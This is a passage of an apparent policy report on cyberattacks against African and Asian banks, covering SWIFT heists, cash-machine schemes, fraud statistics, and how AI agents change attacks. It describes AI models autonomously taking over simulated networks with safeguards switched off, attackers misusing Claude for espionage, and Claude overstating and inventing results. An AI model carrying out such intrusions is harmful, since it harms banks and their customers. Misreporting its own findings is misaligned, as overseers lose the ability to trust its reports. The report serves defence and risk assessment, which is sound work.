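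The table probably leaves out some thefts, since banks had good reason to keep their losses quiet when they could. It also leaves out defenders' successes. Shields describes a Philippine bank where the hackers were active from November 2015 to January 2016 but never sent a false payment. In late 2016 the same hackers reached several Polish banks through the financial regulator's website, but the FBI found no evidence that they transferred any money. Investigators probably discovered that intrusion in time. A list of false payment orders makes banks' own security look worse than it is, because it includes only the banks where that security had already failed.

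### The evidence against North Korea

US prosecutors attribute the Bangladesh theft to a hacking team that security researchers call the Lazarus Group. Their 2018 complaint charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at a company that the US Department of Justice links to North Korean military intelligence. The department's *Indictment* (2020) added two more men and alleged that all three belonged to units of the intelligence agency itself.

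Much of the case rests on accounts that the hackers reused. One email account contained the saved addresses of 37 people at Bangladesh Bank and 17 addresses at Mammoth Screen, a British company planning a television drama set in North Korea. Another account was used to send the fake job applications to Bangladesh Bank and to research an actor in *The Interview*, the Sony Pictures comedy about Kim Jong Un. Ordinary bank robbers would have little reason to care about either production. This seems to be the most persuasive part of the evidence, because it concerns motive as well as technique.

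The FBI also traced connections to North Korean internet addresses. Devices tied to an account that had researched Bangladeshi banks connected repeatedly from one such address in 2014 and early 2015. The user of a second account, one accessed from North Korea, looked up the Vietnamese bank and one of its correspondents before the false orders of December 2015. The same user checked a correspondent bank's time zone days before a theft in 2016, so the timing in the Bangladesh case was probably deliberate.

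Investigators also found closely related software at the banks in Bangladesh, Vietnam and the Philippines, and the same long password at Bangladesh Bank and the African bank. A foreign agency had found a nearly identical password in a separate case that it attributed to North Korea. While trying to log in to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system, the hackers used the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account there. The exchange was another of their targets, and Shields infers that they had confused two break-ins they were running at once.

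Shields accepts that any one similarity in the software might have an innocent explanation, such as programmers selling or sharing code. His argument depends on the number of similarities, and on accounts and internet addresses that support the same conclusion. The argument is strong for the Lazarus Group as a whole but weaker for Park personally, since other people may have used some of the accounts that connect him to the hacking.

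No court has tested these allegations. A complaint has to show only probable cause, which is enough for an arrest but far below the standard for a conviction. The three men remain presumed innocent. The US government holds most of the underlying records. Shields describes two blocks of internet addresses as North Korean, but one is registered to a company in China, and he relies on public sources for the claim that North Korea used it. North Korea's ambassador in London denied the allegations to White and Lee and called them a farce.

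The charges also don't cover every theft in the table. The indictment lists Far Eastern International Bank, the African bank and a bank in Hanoi among the victims, but not NIC Asia or City Union. The method was public knowledge by 2017, and other criminals could have copied it.

If the attribution is right, small banks face opponents who can wait a year to carry out a theft in one night. Being small doesn't protect a bank, because the hackers researched Bangladeshi commercial banks as well as the central bank, and sent their job applications to several of them.

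### Where the weakness was

In the cases Shields describes, the hackers took over the bank's end of the connection and used valid credentials to send genuine SWIFT messages. None of the thefts required breaking into SWIFT's own network.

Correspondent and recipient banks can notice signs of fraud that the victim can't. A correspondent can compare a payment order with years of earlier ones. A recipient bank can see that an account opened with 500 dollars and never used has just received several million. Both also use computers that the hackers haven't entered, so they can check a payment even when the victim's own screens and printouts are unreliable.

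But outside banks usually acted only after the victim asked for help. In Vietnam, Taiwan, Nepal and the African case, the victim noticed the theft first, and the money came back because the request arrived before the thieves cashed out. The exception was Bangladesh Bank, where the Fed held most of the orders without any warning from Dhaka, but the 81 million dollars it did pay out were lost largely because Dhaka's warning came too late. A small bank can't count on a correspondent to spot a theft, and it will do much better if its own staff can spot one within hours.

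To detect fraudulent payments when its SWIFT system is compromised, a bank needs a record of the day's payments that doesn't pass through that system. At Bangladesh Bank, the confirmations, the printer and the Fed's queries all depended on the same SWIFT connection, so the hackers could cut off all three at once. A statement sent directly by the correspondent bank to a separate computer, and read every day including holidays, would have exposed the five payments by Friday. Bangladesh Bank would also have needed a contact in New York who answered the phone at night.

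## What other attacks have hit African and Asian banks?

Thieves who send false SWIFT orders have to get the money through a bank abroad, which is usually where they lose it. Thieves who use cash machines avoid this problem because banks can't recall cash once it has been withdrawn. Other attackers have targeted mobile money platforms, central banks and a government's payment files, or have locked a bank out of its data.

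### Cash machine thefts

When a customer uses another bank's cash machine, a request for approval goes to the customer's own bank through a payment switch. In the scheme that US agencies call FASTCash, intruders tamper with a bank's switch so that machines elsewhere pay out money without the bank's approval. *FASTCash 2.0*, an August 2020 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the FBI and the military's Cyber Command, attributes the scheme to a North Korean intelligence team that has used it since 2016. The agencies also blame the team, which overlaps with the Lazarus Group, for the Bangladesh theft.

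The advisory lists 38 countries where the team had probably targeted financial institutions since 2015. Nine are in Africa, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. In one incident, accomplices withdrew cash in more than 30 countries. The agencies cite public estimates that the team tried to steal nearly 2 billion dollars. That total includes false SWIFT orders, and the attempt on Bangladesh Bank makes up almost half of it, so it is a poor measure of how much the team took from cash machines.

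In 2018, a failed FASTCash theft left an African bank, which the agencies did not name, unable to resume normal cash machine and shop card services for almost two months. By 2020 the team had also begun to target companies that process payments between banks. This is more dangerous for a country like Ghana, where one company connects nearly all the banks, than for a country with several competing processors.

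Cosmos Bank, in the Indian city of Pune, is the best-documented victim of a cash machine theft in Asia. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reports that in August 2018 thieves withdrew 78 crore rupees (780 million) from machines in 28 countries and another 2.5 crore inside India. They also sent 13.92 crore to a bank in Hong Kong using a false SWIFT order. Cash machines accounted for about 85% of the loss. NAFCU, a US association of credit unions, puts the losses at $11.5 million in cash and nearly $2 million by transfer.

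Police recovered about two-fifths of the money sent to Hong Kong in the attack on India's Cosmos Bank. A court convicted 11 people in 2023 and gave none more than four years in prison, according to NDTV's *11 Convicted In India's Biggest Cyberattack On Cosmos Bank* (2023).

Cosmos said that the attackers had reached only its own operating accounts and no customer systems. According to Deccan Herald, the police alleged that the attackers had also stolen card customers' details. Either way, the bank's controls had failed, and customers could not have prevented the theft by guarding their PINs.

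On 10 August, the day before the withdrawals began, the FBI sent banks a confidential warning of a worldwide cash machine theft. It is unclear whether the warning reached anyone in Pune. A bank that received it could have asked the card networks to cap the total its cards could withdraw abroad that weekend. The networks would have had to enforce the cap themselves, because the thieves controlled the bank's own switch.

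### A criminal group working across a region

Criminals with no state backing have also robbed African banks. Group-IB, a security company based in Singapore, and the CERT of the telecoms company Orange tied more than 30 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 to one French-speaking group, which Group-IB named OPERA1ER. The victims were banks, other financial firms and telecoms companies in 15 countries, of which 12 were in Africa and one, Bangladesh, was in Asia.

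Group-IB estimates that OPERA1ER stole at least 11 million dollars and perhaps as much as 30 million, or roughly a few hundred thousand to a million dollars per attack. That is far less than in the best-known SWIFT heists but still a serious loss for a small bank, and many of the victims suffered two attacks.

The group used only tools that anyone could download or buy. It sent carefully written emails, mostly in French, that posed as tax notices or job offers from the central bank that serves eight West African countries. Once inside, it typically spent three to twelve months reading internal documents before taking any money. Like the hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank, it preferred to strike at weekends and on public holidays.

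Most victims ran a digital money platform. The group used stolen passwords to move money out of accounts with large balances on these platforms. In one case, it sent the money to more than 400 customer accounts, whose holders it had hired to withdraw the cash, mostly overnight at cash machines. Investigators could tell from activity on these accounts that the group had recruited the holders three months ahead. If the provider had been looking for such activity, it could probably have seen some of it before the theft.

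OPERA1ER needed to know who ran the platform, what safeguards it had and how to turn a balance into cash. Group-IB thinks the attackers may have learned this from insiders or worked it out slowly from inside the network. They also reached the SWIFT software at at least two banks, but nobody knows whether they stole anything that way.

Group-IB finished its report in 2021 but did not publish it until late 2022. The attackers had noticed the investigation, deleted their accounts and changed some of their methods, so Group-IB waited for them to reappear. In the meantime it contacted 16 affected organisations, and SWIFT had circulated a bulletin about the attackers in June 2021. A mobile money company outside SWIFT could easily have missed both warnings.

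The loss estimate comes from Group-IB alone. Interpol's *Suspected key figure of notorious cybercrime group arrested in joint operation* (2023) gives the same range and number of countries, but it cites work by Group-IB and Orange, and the figures probably come from there, so it should not count as a second estimate.

### Central banks

A central bank settles payments between other banks, so an attack on it can stop payments at banks that were not attacked themselves. This happened in Lesotho, a country of just over 2 million people.

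The Central Bank of Lesotho was attacked on 11 December 2023. The next day, it reported no financial or other loss in its *Press Statement on a Cyber Security Incident* (2023). It had suspended some of its systems to keep the attackers from getting further, and it warned that some payments might be late. A day later, the central bank and the bankers' association announced that no local bank could honour payments to another, according to The Record's *Central Bank of Lesotho facing outages after cyberattack* (2023). Interbank transfers resumed after eight days, Techpoint Africa (2023) reported, but staff had to process them by hand. The delay suggests that the manual process was not ready when the attack came.

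The Central Bank of Lesotho's *2023 Financial Stability Report* (2023) gives a fuller account. The central bank suspended payment and settlement services for about two weeks, households and businesses suffered, and manual processing led to errors and higher costs. Some urgent payments carried penalties for late settlement. The assurance about losses may have been accurate for the central bank's own money, but it left out the costs to others. The report also concludes that the country's payment infrastructure "operated effectively and efficiently during 2023 despite the cyberattack", which is hard to reconcile with a two-week suspension.

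Zambia's central bank did better against the ransomware group Hive in May 2022. The attack disrupted the bank's website and its system for monitoring currency exchange bureaux, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Zambia repels cyber attack*. The core systems kept running. Hill and Mitimingi report in *Zambian central bank refuses to pay hackers* that the bank's technology director said only some test data might have leaked. He saw no need to negotiate and said the bank "told them where to get off".

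Angola's central bank disclosed much less. On 16 January 2024, after reports had begun to circulate, it confirmed that it had been attacked ten days earlier, according to the technology news site Menos Fios (2024). It said that its defences had contained the attack, with no significant effect on its infrastructure or data. Condia's *Angola’s central bank tames latest data breach* (2024) notes that the statement did not identify the attackers or mention any financial loss.

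Angola's central bank publishes a count of attempted attacks, which averaged 250 a day in 2024, down from 350 in 2023 (Notícias ao Minuto, *Angolan central bank registers 100 fewer cyber attacks per day in 2024*, 2024). Such counts probably include many of the automated probes that reach any network on the internet, so a lower number doesn't mean the bank is safer.

The claims that the attacks in Zambia and Angola did little damage come from the central banks themselves. They may be true, but Lesotho's first statement also sounded reassuring, and its later report described much wider harm.

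### Uganda's redirected payments

Uganda's case first looked like an attack by outside hackers. In November 2024 local media reported that thieves had taken about 17 million dollars from the central bank. A junior finance minister told parliament that "our account was hacked" but disputed the sum, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uganda Confirms Central Bank Hacking, Refutes $17 Million Claim* (2024). On 1 December the central bank acknowledged reports of two incidents that had diverted international payments, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Uganda launches investigation into $17m ‘hack’*.

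Investigators soon turned to the finance ministry. Nine of its officials went on trial in November 2026, according to The Observer's *Shs 60bn Bank of Uganda heist trial involving Finance officials begins* (2026). The prosecution alleges that some of them altered payment files or helped alter them, and that others failed to set up safeguards. The court has not reached a verdict.

According to an earlier account in The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, the country's auditor general found that somebody inside the ministry changed the payees on genuine loan repayments before the instructions reached the central bank, which processed them as routine. A payment of 6.1 million dollars meant for the World Bank's lending arm for poor countries went to a company in Tokyo, and the government has not recovered it. Another 8.6 million, meant for the African Development Fund, went to a company in London,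 but 8.2 million of it came back. A third payment, of 6.7 million, was never sent because the payee's name did not match the details of the account, which was in Poland.

The reported losses differ partly because they count different things. Citizen Digital's *Uganda charges finance ministry officials with corruption, money laundering* (2025) reports a loss of at least 21 million dollars. The auditor general's figures reach 21 million only if they include the money returned from London and the payment that never went out. On those figures, the government's final loss was about 6.5 million, including some 400,000 in bank fees and exchange-rate costs on the returned money.

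The evidence for an insider is strong but incomplete, and it shows more clearly where the changes were made than who made them. The auditor general traced the changes to the user accounts of two technology staff at the ministry, and the firewall logs showed no sign of access from outside. Both men deny making the changes. One told investigators that shortly before the first theft he had noticed unusual access that bypassed the firewall. The other said that the changes under his name were made before he normally arrived at work, and that he could not log in remotely. Somebody had also deleted login records.

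The auditor general dates the two thefts to September 2024, but The Observer's report on the trial dates them to March. The earlier date may come from a witness's testimony that the ministry's technology department had reported unusual activity in the system around March.

The same witness said that the government had released 13 billion shillings in the 2022/23 financial year, half of what the ministry had asked for, to upgrade the payment system and two other platforms. But a much cheaper check could have exposed the first theft. The auditor general criticised a treasury official for not asking the central bank after the payment for the SWIFT message, which would have named the company in Tokyo. The second theft came two weeks after the first, so the check might have prevented it. It would have worked equally well whether the thief was a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen password.

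### Ransomware and disruption in 2025 and 2026

Ghana had a serious ransomware case before the outages of November 2026. Interpol disclosed it after Operation Sentinel, a police operation across 19 African countries in late 2025. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, attackers encrypted 100 terabytes of data at a financial institution that Interpol did not name, stole about $120,000 and disrupted critical services. Ghanaian investigators identified the ransomware and built a tool that recovered nearly 30 terabytes.

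The sum stolen is a poor measure of the damage, since rebuilding systems and losing business may have cost the institution far more. About 70 terabytes of the locked data are unaccounted for in Interpol's figures. The institution may have had copies of some of this data, or may not have needed it. If the locked data included the only current record of customers' balances, losing it would have done much more harm than the theft.

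Attackers can also stop payments without breaking into a bank's systems. In late July 2026 a cyberattack hit Unitel, Angola's largest telecoms operator, and cut the connection customers needed to pay by phone or card. A week later, electronic payments were still restricted and people in Luanda were queuing outside bank branches, according to Lusa's *Angola* (2026).

### How much is ordinary fraud?

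Fraud affects far more people than break-ins at banks do. In 2024 Ghana's financial institutions reported 16,733 cases of fraud worth 99 million cedis (about 7.5 million dollars), according to bne IntelliNews' *Ghana’s banking sector faces mounting global scrutiny amid rising internal fraud* (2025). The main types by value included forged documents, identity theft and card fraud. These sums are "value at risk", the money involved before any recoveries.

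In its next report, covering 2025, the central bank counted 24,778 cases worth 101 million cedis. The table combines figures from Graphic Online's *75 Bank staff dismissed as fraud cases surge 48%* and the Ghana Association of Banks' *Insights* (2026). The case numbers for savings institutions are the total minus those for the other two groups.

| Institutions in Ghana | Cases, 2024 | Cases, 2025 | Value at risk, 2024 (million cedis) | Value at risk, 2025 (million cedis) |
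|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 716 | 472 | 75 | 57 |
| Savings and other deposit-taking institutions | 344 | 182 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Payment service providers | 15,673 | 24,124 | 19 | 37 |
| Total, as reported | 16,733 | 24,778 | 99 | 101 |

Payment service providers, such as mobile money companies, account for nearly all the cases but a much smaller share of the money. Their average case in 2025 involved about 1,500 cedis, compared with about 120,000 at a bank. The central bank links the rise in their cases to growing transaction numbers and customers' lack of digital skills, so most of these cases probably involve tricking customers.

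A single case can make up much of a year's total value at risk. In 2024, one forgery case of 53 million cedis accounted for more than half of it, according to BusinessGhana's *Fraud cases drop in 2024 but value at risk rises*. In 2025, more than a third came from one 36 million cedi case of cash suppression, in which staff take a customer's cash and leave it out of the books.

The number of employees reportedly involved in fraud at Ghana's banks and savings institutions fell from 365 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, and dismissals fell from 155 to 75 (Mumuni, 2026, *Staff fraud in banks, SDIs drops by 40% in 2025*). Theft and suppression of cash accounted for three-quarters of the staff cases in 2024 and almost two-thirds in 2025. These institutions recovered only 5% of the value at risk in 2025.

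The losses in Nigeria are larger. Crump, a journalist at an accountants' magazine, reports that financial institutions lost 52.26 billion naira (about 32 million dollars) to fraud in 2024, up from 11.6 billion naira in 2020. Losses from digital payment fraud fell to 25.85 billion naira in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026). Nigeria's central bank credits better monitoring, tighter controls and the linking of bank customers' identity numbers to the national identity register. This may be right, but a few large cases can change a national total substantially in one year, as Ghana's figures show.

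### Do insiders and simple fraud matter more than hackers?

Simple fraud clearly has more victims than bank hacking. Ghana reported nearly 25,000 fraud cases in a year, while a list of the publicly known break-ins at African and Asian banks over a decade would fill only a page or two. The hackers were not always very advanced. OPERA1ER used ordinary tools, and the Uganda thefts may have needed nothing more than an employee's access. A supervisor with two examiners could reasonably have them examine cash handling and mobile money fraud first.

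The 365 employees implicated in Ghana are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. Most were suspected of taking cash, which has little to do with letting hackers into a network. Some may also have been innocent, since the central bank thought that staff who kept their jobs had either been cleared or received lighter punishments. The figure is good evidence that banks need to control cash better, but it is poor evidence of how often insiders take part in cyberattacks.

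Hacking looks much more important when measured by the largest losses. Cosmos Bank lost about 13.5 million dollars in three days, nearly twice the value at risk in all the fraud Ghana reported for 2024. Bangladesh Bank's loss of 81 million dollars equals almost eleven years of Ghanaian fraud at that rate. The comparison is rough because the countries' economies differ in size and many frauds go unreported. The average yearly cost of hacking depends mainly on how often a very large theft succeeds, and there have been too few such thefts to estimate that with any confidence.

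Fraud statistics also leave out almost all outages. The attack on Lesotho's central bank stopped every bank in the country from paying the others, which tricking individual customers or stealing from a till cannot do. The attack would still add nothing to a table like Ghana's, because the central bank reported no theft.

Most of a bank's controls protect against more than one of these threats. Requiring two people to approve a large payment makes theft harder both for a dishonest clerk and for a hacker using the clerk's password. Comparing records with another institution every day would have helped in Uganda and Bangladesh. Ransomware is the main exception, because comparing records does not restore them.

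### Was AI involved?

Nobody has shown that any of the attacks described here needed AI. Most of them took place before AI agents could carry out much of a break-in, and the attackers relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and patience. In its account of the Ghanaian ransomware case, one of the more recent, Interpol doesn't attribute the attack to AI.

According to EconoTimes, a documented exception outside this group of banks is a campaign against roughly 30 organisations that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work with little human help. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its account named no Nigerian bank as a target. In November 2026 the Nigerian central bank's head of risk management warned that criminals could use AI to imitate voices, write malicious code and automate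 attacks, but he was describing a danger rather than a known case.

The attacks on Ghana's banks in November 2026 would be a more direct exception, if the evidence supports what the central bank has said about an agent swarm. Earlier attackers may also have used AI without anyone noticing. An email written by an AI model can look just like one written by a person, and the best evidence of who or what wrote it is usually on the attacker's computer.

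## What does AI change for someone attacking a bank?

The theft from Bangladesh Bank took more than a year to prepare, and OPERA1ER usually spent three to twelve months inside a network before it took any money. Much of that time went on skilled work, such as finding a way in, reading documents and moving from one computer to the next. AI models can now do some of this work. People who warn about the change make four claims: that AI reduces the cost of an attack and the skill it requires, makes attacks faster, lets attackers hit more targets at once, and makes impersonation in local languages more convincing. Controlled tests support the first claim well, but almost no published evidence supports the last.

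### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and instructs AI models to take them over. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

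The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. A large bank with a security operations centre should take more reassurance from this than a small bank in Accra or Dhaka, which may have nobody watching its network at night.

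AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every run they completed. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

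| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better secured) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

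Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

The result does not show that AI can break into any bank. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so ordinary users would probably get much less help. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI. A fault in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). All 23 successes were on one small network, with no real users and none of the old equipment that real organisations accumulate.

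The tests show that AI can do the break-in, but the simulated companies were not banks, and the models did not have to move any money. Breaking in was only the first part of the thefts in Bangladesh and elsewhere. A thief also has to understand how the bank makes payments and have accounts ready from which somebody can collect the money.

### Cost and skill

The median successful run on Zero Energy cost 168 dollars in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about 50 dollars (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). These sums would not deter anyone hoping to steal a million dollars. The head of a Ghanaian payments company estimates that running an agent costs 200 dollars a month (The New Statesman, 2026, *AI agents launch low-cost cyberattacks against financial systems*), and AISI's results make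 his estimate plausible.

These costs are for models whose developers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Attackers can avoid such controls by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones was also cheaper with open models, at roughly 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far, so its price per attempt understates what a successful attack would cost.

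Open models have become more capable since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released for download in November 2026, performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three newer networks with stronger security (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model similar in ability to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, between about March and June 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and AISI is uncertain whether the gap will stay the same. Still, that would leave little time for a bank that needs months to replace an old system or hire a security specialist.

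AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The growth is much better established than its exact rate, because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more and many of the human times are estimates.

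AI has lowered the skill an attacker needs less evenly than it has lowered the cost. Someone who could never have broken into a company network may soon be able to have a model do it, but would still be a beginner at recruiting people to open accounts or knowing which payments a correspondent bank would find odd. Experienced bank thieves already have these skills, so they may gain more from AI than beginners, at least at first.

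### Speed

The most quoted figures on attackers' speed come from CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software and services. Adrian and colleagues cite its finding that attackers took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to another in the same network. In extreme cases they moved within seconds and began copying data out within minutes.

The IMF note calls the 29-minute average a 65% reduction over the year, but CrowdStrike put the previous year's average at 48 minutes, which would make the reduction about 40%. The 65% is probably the increase in speed. The average is good evidence that attackers are getting faster, but it covers intruders with and without AI, so it is weak evidence that AI is the reason. An intruder can also move quickly without AI by using a stolen password that works on several machines.

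CrowdStrike also reports that activity by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. This number depends on which attackers the company sees and which of them it recognises as AI users. It could have risen because known groups started using AI for minor jobs, such as translating emails, without doing more damage. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, though that does not make its figures wrong.

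Zero Energy measures speed differently, by the time needed to take over a whole target. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. A bank that noticed the first signs would therefore have had hours to respond, but only if somebody was at work. A security team that works 40 hours a week is absent for the other 128, so an intruder who arrives at a random time has about a three in four chance of finding nobody there. The thieves in Dhaka and West Africa increased that chance by attacking on weekends and holidays.

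With 29 minutes to act, even calling an employee at home may be too slow. The first response would have to be automatic, such as software that cuts a suspicious computer off from the network. Adrian and colleagues recommend this kind of "machine-speed defense". But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker usually loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a defender's agent could itself cause an outage by wrongly disconnecting the core banking system.

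### More targets, and who is using AI

A human expert can work on only a few networks at a time, but an attacker can run many copies of an agent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attempts on a hundred networks would cost about $17,000. Small banks have had some protection because they weren't worth an expert's time, and they would lose most of that protection if attempts became that cheap.

Evidence that attackers are already doing this on a large scale is recent and includes no figures. In September 2026 officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches, and they still had not by early November (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin,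 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

These statements can both be true, because if attackers switch from working by hand to using AI agents, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even when the total does not. The NCSC published no count of either, so it is too early to tell how many of the AI-assisted attacks are additional. It also described what British organisations were reporting, which may differ from what happens to banks in Africa and Asia. In Ghana, the central bank governor spoke of an "agent swarm", but the central bank had not confirmed that the attackers used AI, according to The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026).

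The NCSC named Artex as the AI attack tool receiving the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it in a compromise of the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it. Neither report shows that the attackers would have failed without it. In the NCSC's view, tools like this give a typical attacker no new capability, but they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

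The agency also found the tools noisy, meaning that their activity is easy to detect. Later tools could be quieter, but for now the noise helps only banks that keep records of activity on their networks and have people or software to read them.

### Impersonation in local languages

AI systems can write convincing messages, imitate voices and invent false identities in large numbers. Adrian and colleagues consider this a serious danger to trust in banks and payments, but give no figures for African or Asian languages. No published trial seems to have tested whether bank staff or customers are more likely to believe an AI-written message in Twi or Bengali than one a fraudster wrote without AI.

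AI's ability to write in local languages may not help attackers much in getting into a bank. Bank employees in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria do much of their work in English, and those in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire in French. Criminals could already write well enough in both. As far as anyone knows, the fake job applications to Bangladesh Bank and OPERA1ER's French tax notices worked without AI. AI probably helps more by tailoring each message to its reader, which used to take research.

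Many customers use mobile money in a language that few foreign criminals speak. AI could let foreign gangs defraud them in that language, or let local gangs, who already speak it, hold hundreds of conversations at once. How well this works in a given language will depend on the model, and probably on how much text and speech in that language its developer had for training. Police or mobile money providers could find out whether this is happening by recording the language and apparent origin of fraud attempts, which would cost much less than most security projects.

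Voice imitation is the more immediate problem for banks, because many of them confirm payments by phone. A clerk can no longer treat a familiar voice as proof of who is calling, but can still hang up and call the number in the bank's records.

### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign it detected that September is still the best-known account of AI agents carrying out real break-ins. Human operators chose the targets, which included financial institutions, and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work. The operators had to check Claude's claims, which reduced the benefit of automation.

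Security researchers objected that Anthropic had not released the technical traces that other defenders normally get after such an incident, so nobody outside the company could confirm its account or search their own networks for the same intruders. It was also unclear how Anthropic had arrived at the 80–90% figure. The attackers had mostly used familiar, freely available tools and had broken into few of their targets. Some critics also suspected Anthropic of advertising, since an AI company may benefit from a story about how capable its model is.

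The complaint about missing traces is the strongest, because it affects what defenders could do with the report. The suspicion about motives is weaker. Anthropic was also admitting that a foreign government's hackers had misused its product, and only Anthropic had the full record of their requests. The low success rate matters less than it seems, because a campaign that costs little can fail at most of its targets and still be worth running.

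In 2025 critics could reasonably doubt that any model could carry out a long series of attack steps with so little human help. By December 2026, models had done so in AISI's controlled tests without any human help. These tests don't confirm the percentage that Anthropic gave for the 2025 campaign, which remains one company's estimate.

### When the victim's own AI is the weak point

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, nearly 80 times what the thieves got from Bangladesh Bank. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that suspicion fell on North Korea within days. The FBI later blamed North Korean hackers, according to The Record, but no court has tested the accusation.

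Binance found that the thieves had prepared for months, held fake job interviews and used one of its internal AI tools (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026). The interviews were much like the false job applications in Dhaka. Binance's findings suggest a different lesson from the one drawn a few days earlier by the commentator in Sinkewicz's headline, who took the theft as a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) links the theft to employees who wrote software largely by instructing an AI model.

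Ori Segal, a security executive, argued that the other steps needed no AI. He told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did.

An AI tool is useful to a programmer because it can read code, run commands and reach other systems, and an intruder who gains control of the tool can do the same. A bank with few programmers has good reason to want such tools, since they could help it fix old software that nobody has time to maintain, but it may also have nobody to check what the tools can reach. Officials at Nigeria's central bank have urged banks to limit the access they give to AI agents. A bank could start by making sure that no AI tool can approve a payment, change a payee or read the passwords of staff who can do either.

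The size of the loss is less applicable to banks. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually final within minutes and do not pass through a correspondent bank that could block them. A bank that lost control of its payment system in the same way would still have some chance of getting a transfer stopped abroad.

### Does AI invent attacks or enlarge them?

Adrian and colleagues argue that AI matters more for making known attacks faster, more automatic and more widespread than for creating new kinds of attack. The UK's NCSC similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Richard Horne, the agency's head, attributes the danger to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find in large numbers.

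The known incidents fit this view. In November 2026 the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses AI agents were exploiting was new, and that good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That summer, models from four leading AI companies got into real organisations' systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as using exposed login details.

The main counterevidence is the test against Zero Energy, which had few of the routine lapses that the NCSC describes. The models devised new techniques to get past its defences. Taking control of a company's network is not a new kind of crime, but a bank that has done the basics well can no longer assume that only a government's best hackers could get in. The NCSC's response to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes AI progress as changing the risk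 calculation for all organisations.

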